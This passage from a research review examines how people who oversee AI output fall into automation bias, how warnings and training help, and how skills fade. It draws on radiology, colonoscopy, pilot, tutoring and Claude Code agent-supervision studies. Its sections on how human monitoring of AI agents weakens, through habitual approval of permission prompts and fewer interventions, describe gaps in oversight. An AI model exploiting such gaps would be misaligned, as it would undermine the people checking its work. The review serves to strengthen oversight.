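Another experiment found much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates agreed with expert opinion and others were deliberately misleading. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with good estimates and 45.3% of cases with misleading ones. For cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with good estimates and 89.3% of cases with misleading ones.

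Surprisingly, the residents resisted bad advice better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, probably because the residents' cases came with the findings already described in words. The residents only had to know what the findings implied, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The misleading estimates the residents saw were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easier to doubt. Experience seems to protect people from bad advice best when the evidence against it is clear and they know what that evidence means.

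*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the same direction among 21 clinicians who judged written records with the help of diagnostic software. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right two-thirds of the time. These figures are weak evidence because the published percentages imply only about ten such decisions in total.

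In an experiment on tutoring decisions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI Knows Best?*) found that experienced tutors followed wrong AI advice less often than non-tutors did, but also overrode correct advice more often. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for flagging the AI's output. A study that counted only commission errors (following wrong advice) would have overstated how well they oversaw the AI.

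None of these studies could randomly assign experience, so the seniors may differ from the juniors in other ways, for instance because weaker trainees left or changed specialty. The seniors' advantage was also mostly subject knowledge, which takes years to build and protects overseers only while they can judge the case at least partly for themselves.

### Warnings

A warning of a sentence or two on the screen is at the other extreme of cost. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings on people who imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a made-up disease. They judged whether images of tissue had more dark cells or more light cells. A simulated AI system gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind. The task was easy, and people who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of those images.

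| Experiment | Warning | Errors where the AI was wrong: warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of this system's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Experiment 1 also had a group who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as in the warning. Their error rate was 20%, not reliably different from that of either other group. When the AI was right, people who had read the warning did just as well as the others.

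The third experiment repeated the second with an added group working without AI, and this time the benefit nearly vanished. After the AI was switched off, the warned group misclassified 15% of the critical images, the unwarned group 24% and the group who had never had AI advice 6%. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in this phase. Only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group without advice, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, and that comparison is the one that would show whether the warning worked.

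Perhaps the warnings had so little effect because they told people what they already knew. In the first experiment, the group given no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time; the true figure was 17%. Like Skitka's students, they knew the machine made mistakes but failed to apply that knowledge to the case in front of them.

Warnings about particular cases could address this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group was shown a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, averaged from three other language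 models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

All of these physicians had taken AI training, so the 7.6 points are what the warnings added to it. The trial did not test the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings separately, but the ratings seem more likely to have produced the effect, because physicians could use them to see which recommendations to doubt. However, if the models that produce the ratings make the same mistake as the first model, they will rate its wrong recommendation green.

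### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

A course on AI could leave people feeling better protected than they are. None of these trials measured overseers' confidence before and after a course, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Among Greek teachers who rated themselves as highly competent with technology, the AI label widened the error on harsh grades by about 0.49 points. Among less confident teachers, the effect was small and could have been zero. The label also had a clear effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees, but not on those with only a bachelor's degree. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". These differences may not hold up, because the uncertainty ranges for some of the groups overlap. Self-rated competence with technology is also different from having taken a course in how AI systems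 fail.

In the study of autism diagnosis, clinicians' confidence in their decisions stayed high whether the software was right or wrong. The radiology residents were better at noticing bad AI estimates. On a scale of 1 to 5, senior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimates fell from 5 for good ones to 1 for misleading ones, while junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3. This thin evidence suggests that subject knowledge helps people tell when to trust a system, but there is no sign yet that comfort with technology does.

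### What is worth teaching

Teaching people about automation bias is the type of training with the strongest evidence. In a randomised comparison, Skitka's lesson on the bias reduced actual errors more than telling participants to verify did. But this was one experiment on students, who could check the automation against gauges that were always right, whereas an overseer checking a language model's legal argument has no equally reliable reference.

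Practice on real failures comes second, and may well be the better method. Bahner and colleagues found that it led to more checking than simply telling people that the aid could fail. This evidence is limited because it concerns checking rather than errors and comes from 24 people.

Trainees who see many failures during practice may also learn just to use the AI less, rather than when to rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. To be useful, the exercises have to show where the system tends to fail and where it can be relied on, and someone has to update them when the model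 changes.

Megalokonomou, whose team is developing a training programme for teachers, also thinks that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She wants to show them "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". Training that combines a lesson with practice can be simple. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then do a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

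General warnings helped in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments but made almost no difference to people's use of AI advice in the third. They are cheap, so an employer may as well include them, but should not count them as training.

There is no good evidence that any of the three methods reduces omission errors. Skitka's lesson did not, and the experiments on warnings tested only how people respond to wrong advice. None of the trials retested people months later, so employers have no basis for deciding how often to repeat whichever method they adopt.

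## Experiments on how fast skills fade without practice

The best evidence on how long overseer training might last comes from studies of other skills. This evidence is easy to misread because people can do badly without a machine for three different reasons.

If an AI system starts drafting a hospital's radiology reports, an experienced radiologist who no longer reads scans unaided may forget how to do it, which is skill decay. A trainee who has always started from the AI's draft may never learn, which is a form of deskilling. When the system is down, either of them may give up sooner on a difficult scan because they are used to quick answers, even if they have lost no knowledge.

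A refresher course can restore skills that an experienced radiologist has forgotten, but a trainee who never learned them needs the original training. Someone who still has the skills but has stopped trying may not need either. Psychologists have studied forgetting for over a century, sometimes over years, but mostly in skills that have little to do with AI. Experiments on learning and effort with AI are recent, and the main ones described here lasted about an hour or less.

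### How fast people forget

The largest review of forgetting is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), which pools 1,344 effects from 457 reports. In these studies, people learned a skill, used it little or not at all for a time, and then took another test. Their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. They lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13. Losing one standard deviation takes an average trainee down to about the 16th percentile of newly trained people.

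*The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, a randomised study of surgical suturing, shows a similar difference between accuracy and speed. By median score, trainees who stopped practising had lost about 70% of their improvement in quality after six months, but only about a quarter of their improvement in speed. Those who kept practising at home had lost nothing on either measure. If overseers forget in the same way, they may not notice, because they would still be working at nearly their old pace.

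Skill loss varies widely around the average. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, novices kept an estimated 68% of their reduction in errors after a year (uncertainty range 25% to 92%). They would have kept about 20% at the average rate of decay in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that is an earlier version of the same review. In the dissertation's data, the length of the gap after training explained only about 14% of the real differences between accuracy results. Accuracy held up better on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, and complex tasks generally held up better than simple ones.

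Most of the gaps were also short. Of the 493 in the main analysis, 44% lasted less than a week and only 14 lasted more than a year, so the estimates for long gaps are based on few studies.

### Working out a refresher interval

If accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, the loss that builds up before each refresher is simple to calculate:

yearly refresher: 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 standard deviations

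quarterly refresher: 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 standard deviations

A person who was average after training would be at about the 17th percentile of newly trained people just before a yearly refresher, and at about the 41st just before a quarterly one.

This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it doesn't fit the other headline figure. In the dissertation, training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations. At 0.08 a month, losing half of that would take more than nine months, not 6.5. The discrepancy arises because Tatel's fitted line does not start at zero. It starts with a loss of 0.25 and then falls by slightly less than 0.08 a month. People may lose some skill within days of their last practice session, faster than a straight line would suggest. But the drop could partly come from the method, since a much smaller set of results, calculated differently, showed an initial loss of only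 0.07. The truth may well lie between the two middle columns of this table:

| Time between refreshers | Loss from the monthly rate alone | Loss including the initial drop | Training gain left, including the initial drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.24 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 1.18 | 20% |

These are the peak losses, reached just before each refresher. They are the right figures for an emergency that comes once in several years, since it could come at that point. For an overseer who checks output daily, the average loss between refreshers matters more. Calculated from the monthly rate alone, the average is half the peak, or 0.48 for a yearly refresher and 0.12 for a quarterly one. These figures assume that each refresher fully restores people's skills to their level after training.

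Frequent refreshers can be shorter than the original course. In one of the earliest studies that Tatel describes, published in 1906, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Swift and other early experimenters, who often used themselves as subjects, relearned their skills in less time than they had first needed. Faster relearning helps someone returning from leave, who can warm up first, but it does not help an overseer who has to catch a dangerous error on the first attempt.

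Some of the practice may not require a course. When people had occasional chances to use a skill during the gap, or had already taken an earlier retest, their accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly than other people's. The studies compared here also differed in other ways, but the suturing experiment, which assigned practice at random, found an effect in the same direction. A short test with planted errors might therefore maintain an overseer's skill in addition to measuring it.

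### Judging AI output is a different skill

The refresher calculation is only a rough guide for overseers, mainly because Tatel and Ackerman studied skills with a motor component, such as suturing and resuscitation, whereas checking a legal brief or a diagnosis involves hardly any movement. The dissertation explicitly excludes visual search and recognition tests, which are more like looking for errors.

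Older evidence suggests that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, as Tatel reports it, found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. But about half of its results came from gaps of a week or less, and some of its cognitive tasks involved memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how fast professional judgement fades. Tatel also found that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones, which would suggest that overseers' skills fade more slowly, though the complex tasks in that review also involved movement. The skill of judging AI output could fade faster or slower than 0.08 a month.

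Research on professionals has not filled this gap. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, the health-care literature on fading skills mostly concerns risky procedures such as surgery and resuscitation. In *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies, focusing on complex cognitive skills in workplaces such as power stations and chemical plants. They warn that findings about motor skills do not simply transfer to handling highly automated processes. They conclude that even minor refreshers reduce the decay of complex cognitive skills, but describe the research on such refreshers as limited.

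Most retention studies also test people who have stopped using the skill, whereas an overseer works every day. A lawyer who checks contracts drafted by an AI system is unlikely to forget what an indemnity clause is, but may hardly ever draft a clause from scratch or research a point of law without help. If the system seldom makes mistakes, the lawyer also gets little practice at finding them, however many contracts he or she reads. The decay figures are more relevant to these rarely practised skills than to the job as a whole.

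The standard deviations in these reviews measure the spread of scores between people, so they are a different unit from the standard deviations used in d′, the measure of an overseer's sensitivity. A yearly loss of 0.96 standard deviations therefore does not mean that d′ falls by 0.96, and converting one into the other requires data from the task itself.

Finally, the arithmetic covers only forgetting. When overseer literacy goes out of date because the model has changed, repeating the old course more often would not help.

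### Working without AI after working with it

People can get worse within a quarter of an hour, which is too fast to be explained by forgetting over months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on a total of 1,222 people. In each, some participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar, while the others worked without AI throughout. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and receive one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

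| Experiment | Problems solved without AI: after AI help | Never had AI | Problems skipped: after AI help | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is too large because of how people were excluded, a problem Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by asking the AI. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with AI, so more of the weakest people probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The gap was still statistically significant,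 but the difference in skipping no longer was.

The skipped problems are partial evidence on whether people were trying less or had learned less. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half the difference in problems solved, so skipping would explain only about half of that gap even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The remaining errors could come from careless attempts or from less practice, and these experiments cannot separate the two.

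The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and they may have felt cheated when the assistant was taken away. A nurse or an engineer with a reputation to protect would have more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts a day or builds up with months of use. They mention another randomised trial, by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting losses.

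### Slower learning

A longer experiment found weaker effects. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles about putting six objects in the right order. Everyone took a test without AI, practised for 20 minutes, then took another test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other two groups could give up a few points to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. One of these two groups gave up fewer points per request than the other.

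Almost everybody improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. The difference between the cheap-AI group and the group without AI passes only a lenient statistical test, so it could easily be chance. Accuracy in the closing test was about the same in all three groups, but the cheap-AI group averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. Cheap AI seems at most to have slowed people's learning, and they did not lose a skill they already had.

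People's scores with AI were a poor guide to how well they could do alone. When Wu and colleagues used practice scores to predict final test scores, they overestimated the scores of people who had used AI and underestimated the scores of those who had not. Employers who want to know whether overseers still have their subject knowledge should therefore test them without the system.

The experiment closest to AI oversight is Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers (January 2026). Wu and colleagues report its finding that AI assistance can weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills they need to check AI-written code. A programmer who learns a new tool by letting AI do the work may finish the job and still be unable to review the next one. The study was small and concerns how people learn, so it cannot show how quickly an experienced programmer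 forgets.

### Hints and independent effort

Using AI does not always have this effect. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had AI how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, 11 points below their score on the opening test. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, 5 points above their opening score and about the same as people who never had AI.

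People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so we can't conclude that hints caused the better result. The groups scored similarly on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed differences in ability or motivation. The 37 people who had AI but reported never using it worked in much the same conditions as the group without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems compared with that group's 77%. The sample is small, but the most likely explanation is that they were better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.

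Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarise. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on their own afterwards, and a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests they made was not clearly related to improvement. Here too, participants chose for themselves when and how often to ask for help.

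These results make it reasonable to have trainee overseers attempt a case before they see the AI's answer, and to give them hints before full solutions.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It identifies a pattern in practice records that was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper attributes this difference to qualifying rounds without AI, which it says select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The data are observational, so differences in talent or ambition may explain the result instead.

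### Measuring how long error detection lasts

None of these studies taught people to find errors in AI output and then measured that skill again months later. The retention reviews cover long gaps without practice, but mostly for physical skills. The experiments with AI test whether people can do a task alone, which is only part of what an overseer needs. A nurse may treat patients well without AI and still be bad at noticing when an alert is wrong.

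Researchers designing the missing study can draw on the older research. Tatel recommends testing a separate group of people after each gap, because a test at three months counts as practice for the test at twelve. Researchers should also score the first attempts separately, since people relearn quickly once a test begins, and record both speed and accuracy, since people can trade one for the other.

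A study of overseers would also need to have people check output from both the model they trained on and the model then in use at each retest. A decline on the old model's output would show how much they had forgotten. If they did even worse on the new model's output, its errors might be harder for everyone to spot, or the training might be out of date. Giving the same test to a newly trained group would help researchers tell which. An employer could then decide whether overseers need the same course more often or a different course.

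## What happens to skills and attention on the job

Experiments on AI assistance are usually short, and little depends on the participants' answers. Studies of professionals at work cover months or years and involve real patients and code, but researchers rarely control who uses the AI or what else changes during the study.

The best-known of these studies concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

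The centres installed an AI system in late 2021 that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

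The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% (226) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% (145) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% (186) |

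Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

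### What else changed in Poland

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, and a lot did. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may simply have been more tired or had less time.

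The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so it cannot show whether they were hurrying. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after statistical adjustment. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of all patients.

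The decline was also uneven. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest; at one, the rate fell by 12.1 points from 39.7%. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The women did only about a quarter of the examinations without AI but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall, though their sex is unlikely to be the reason. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain the large falls at the best centres.

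An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3% in examinations with AI. The Polish data fit two explanations. One is that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection both with and without AI. The other, which Budzyń and colleagues prefer, is that exposure to AI makes doctors worse on their own, so trials that compare AI-assisted and unassisted examinations by the same doctors overstate the benefit of AI.

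Even if the AI did cause the decline, "skill decay" is probably the wrong name for it. These doctors never stopped practising, and Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less with AI assistance, as if waiting for the system to point something out.

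### Switching the AI off for practice

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who get reliable help with one part of a task may move their attention to other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Their letter, which shares the study's title, calls this skill reallocation and considers it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

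Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have sessions with the AI off.

The Polish doctors already had something like this practice. The AI was off for nearly half of their examinations after it arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. If the AI caused the drop, then working without it on some days was not enough to keep performance up. A practice session would probably need a goal and feedback, such as a second doctor reviewing the recording for missed growths. The audits may be the more useful half of the advice, because a hospital would at least learn from them whether it has a problem.

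In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study that followed endoscopists at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had an AI system, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate in their unassisted work, and the others showed no significant change.

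Three years is a much longer exposure than three months, but doctors could also improve over that time for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed in the same data that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in those with it. They suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. The *Reply to Henry and East* points out that these numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so they were not hard to spot. It says unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That seems right to me about the cancers,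 but the exchange exposes a weakness in the detection rate, which counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a dangerous one.

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is a Norwegian one, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in total. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

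| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69), but allows a fall of up to about 5 points. The result for the less experienced group is weaker, because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group was also still learning, which could have masked a loss.

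Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the AI is gone. This would be good news for the doctors' underlying skill but less so for oversight, because an overseer who works with a system every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors and has no time to readjust if the system suddenly fails.

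A much larger American study had the comparison sites that the Polish one lacked. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 hospitals and clinics for veterans received AI systems, in randomised order, and 97 others did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Comparison sites in Poland would have revealed any general decline there. But the American data do not record which examinations used the AI, so they cannot show how the same doctors did without it. One in four of the endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the AI too much.

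### Pilots who fly on autopilot

Airline pilots have had this problem for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. As they arrived in the airport's area, they did not make errors in course, speed or altitude reliably more often with both off than with the autopilot on. They flew the approach to landing only by hand, and did not do reliably worse without the flight director than with it.

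Partial automation caused more trouble. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they strayed from their assigned speed in 38% of cases if they steered by hand while the flight director gave steering cues and the automatic throttle controlled the engines, compared with 6% when they flew without the flight director. They also made more speed errors with partial automation on arrival, though that difference could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with how the automatic throttle works when the autopilot is off, or with pilots' understanding of it. A misunderstanding would be a gap in knowledge of the automation rather than in flying skill.

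Mental skills had faded more. All the pilots had once learned to navigate by radio beacons without the computer, but none still practised it. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced faults, such as a wrong altimeter reading. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Recognising a failed instrument closely resembles the work of overseeing an AI system.

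About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% with partial automation and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. With only 16 pilots, it is unclear whether inattention had eroded their skills or whether less skilled pilots find it harder to stay engaged.

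Casner and colleagues think active supervision can be a form of practice. When the computer works out where the aircraft should begin its descent, for example, the crew is supposed to make a rough calculation too. A pilot who does this keeps using the skill, unlike one who programs the route and forgets about it. Their view suggests that the damage Bainbridge feared, from monitoring that deprives operators of practice, depends partly on how operators monitor.

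In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, newly trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to handle the controls but lost much of their ability to recall procedures. American flying rules reflect the difference between these kinds of skill. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but they lose the right to fly by instruments, which demands more thought, after only six months.

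In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an advisory safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner's results raise a doubt about the alert's emphasis, because a pilot who steers by hand while the computer still navigates is practising the skill that lasts longest. Pilots would exercise the skills that fade by navigating without the computer and looking for faults without the warning system.

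### People who supervise coding agents

Software engineers are the first large group to supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to describe how they do it. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. Users can also let it act without asking and interrupt it when they want to.

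New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages, typically 45 seconds long.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they are needed.

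That is plausible, because approving every step may not have achieved much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and warns that manual review "can become habitual". Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so 97% might be the right rate. To find out, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many users refuse. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour fewer prompts, since companies' developers submit about 25% more code changes for review when they use the automatic mode.

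The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of better-aimed oversight than it looks. A person who no longer approves each action has to interrupt to stop one, so some increase would follow even if their vigilance had not changed. The interruption figures also leave out refused permission requests, which are interventions too. The Decoder writes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

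Most interruptions are not clearly about catching mistakes either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data do not show whether users were right to interrupt, or how many errors nobody caught. Experienced users may also differ from new ones because people who dislike the tool give up early.

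People supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that people are involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but people still have to notice the mistakes it makes confidently.

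Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less makes sense if the agent needs less help, but it also gives people less practice at spotting the failures that remain. Claude Code users also spend a lot of time with the tool, averaging 20 hours a week according to a later Anthropic analysis.

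Agents can also increase the amount of code that people have to check. Suppose an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code now has 40 times as much to review. Code that used to get an hour's attention would get 12 minutes if the engineer spent all eight hours of the workday on review, and 90 seconds if only the original hour were available. The time pressure would probably be less severe in practice, because not every line needs the same scrutiny, and automated tests and other AI systems can do some of the checking. Training won't teach people to read code 40 times faster, but it could help them choose which parts to read. To do that, they would need to know where the current model tends to fail.

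### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Overseers also have to stay interested in the work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on anything it did badly. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

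The workload was light, at about 60 conversations per tutor over the term, and the tutors generally found it tolerable. But they disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and from one another, and could not see whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before they affected what students saw. The researchers used them to update the assistant only once.

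Towards the end, the tutors got a redesigned interface. It had a filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating. They also valued a feature for sharing conversations with colleagues. But they were still unsure whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if overseers never find out what their interventions achieve.

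The same problem limits learning on the job. A tutor who flags a bad explanation but never hears whether the lecturer agreed, or whether the assistant improved, cannot get better at flagging. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether boredom made them less accurate. It also involved only eight people, all advanced students in computing fields. Even so, an employer who relies on daily oversight to keep people's skills fresh should at least show them what came of their reports.

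### Long exposure and uncertain causes

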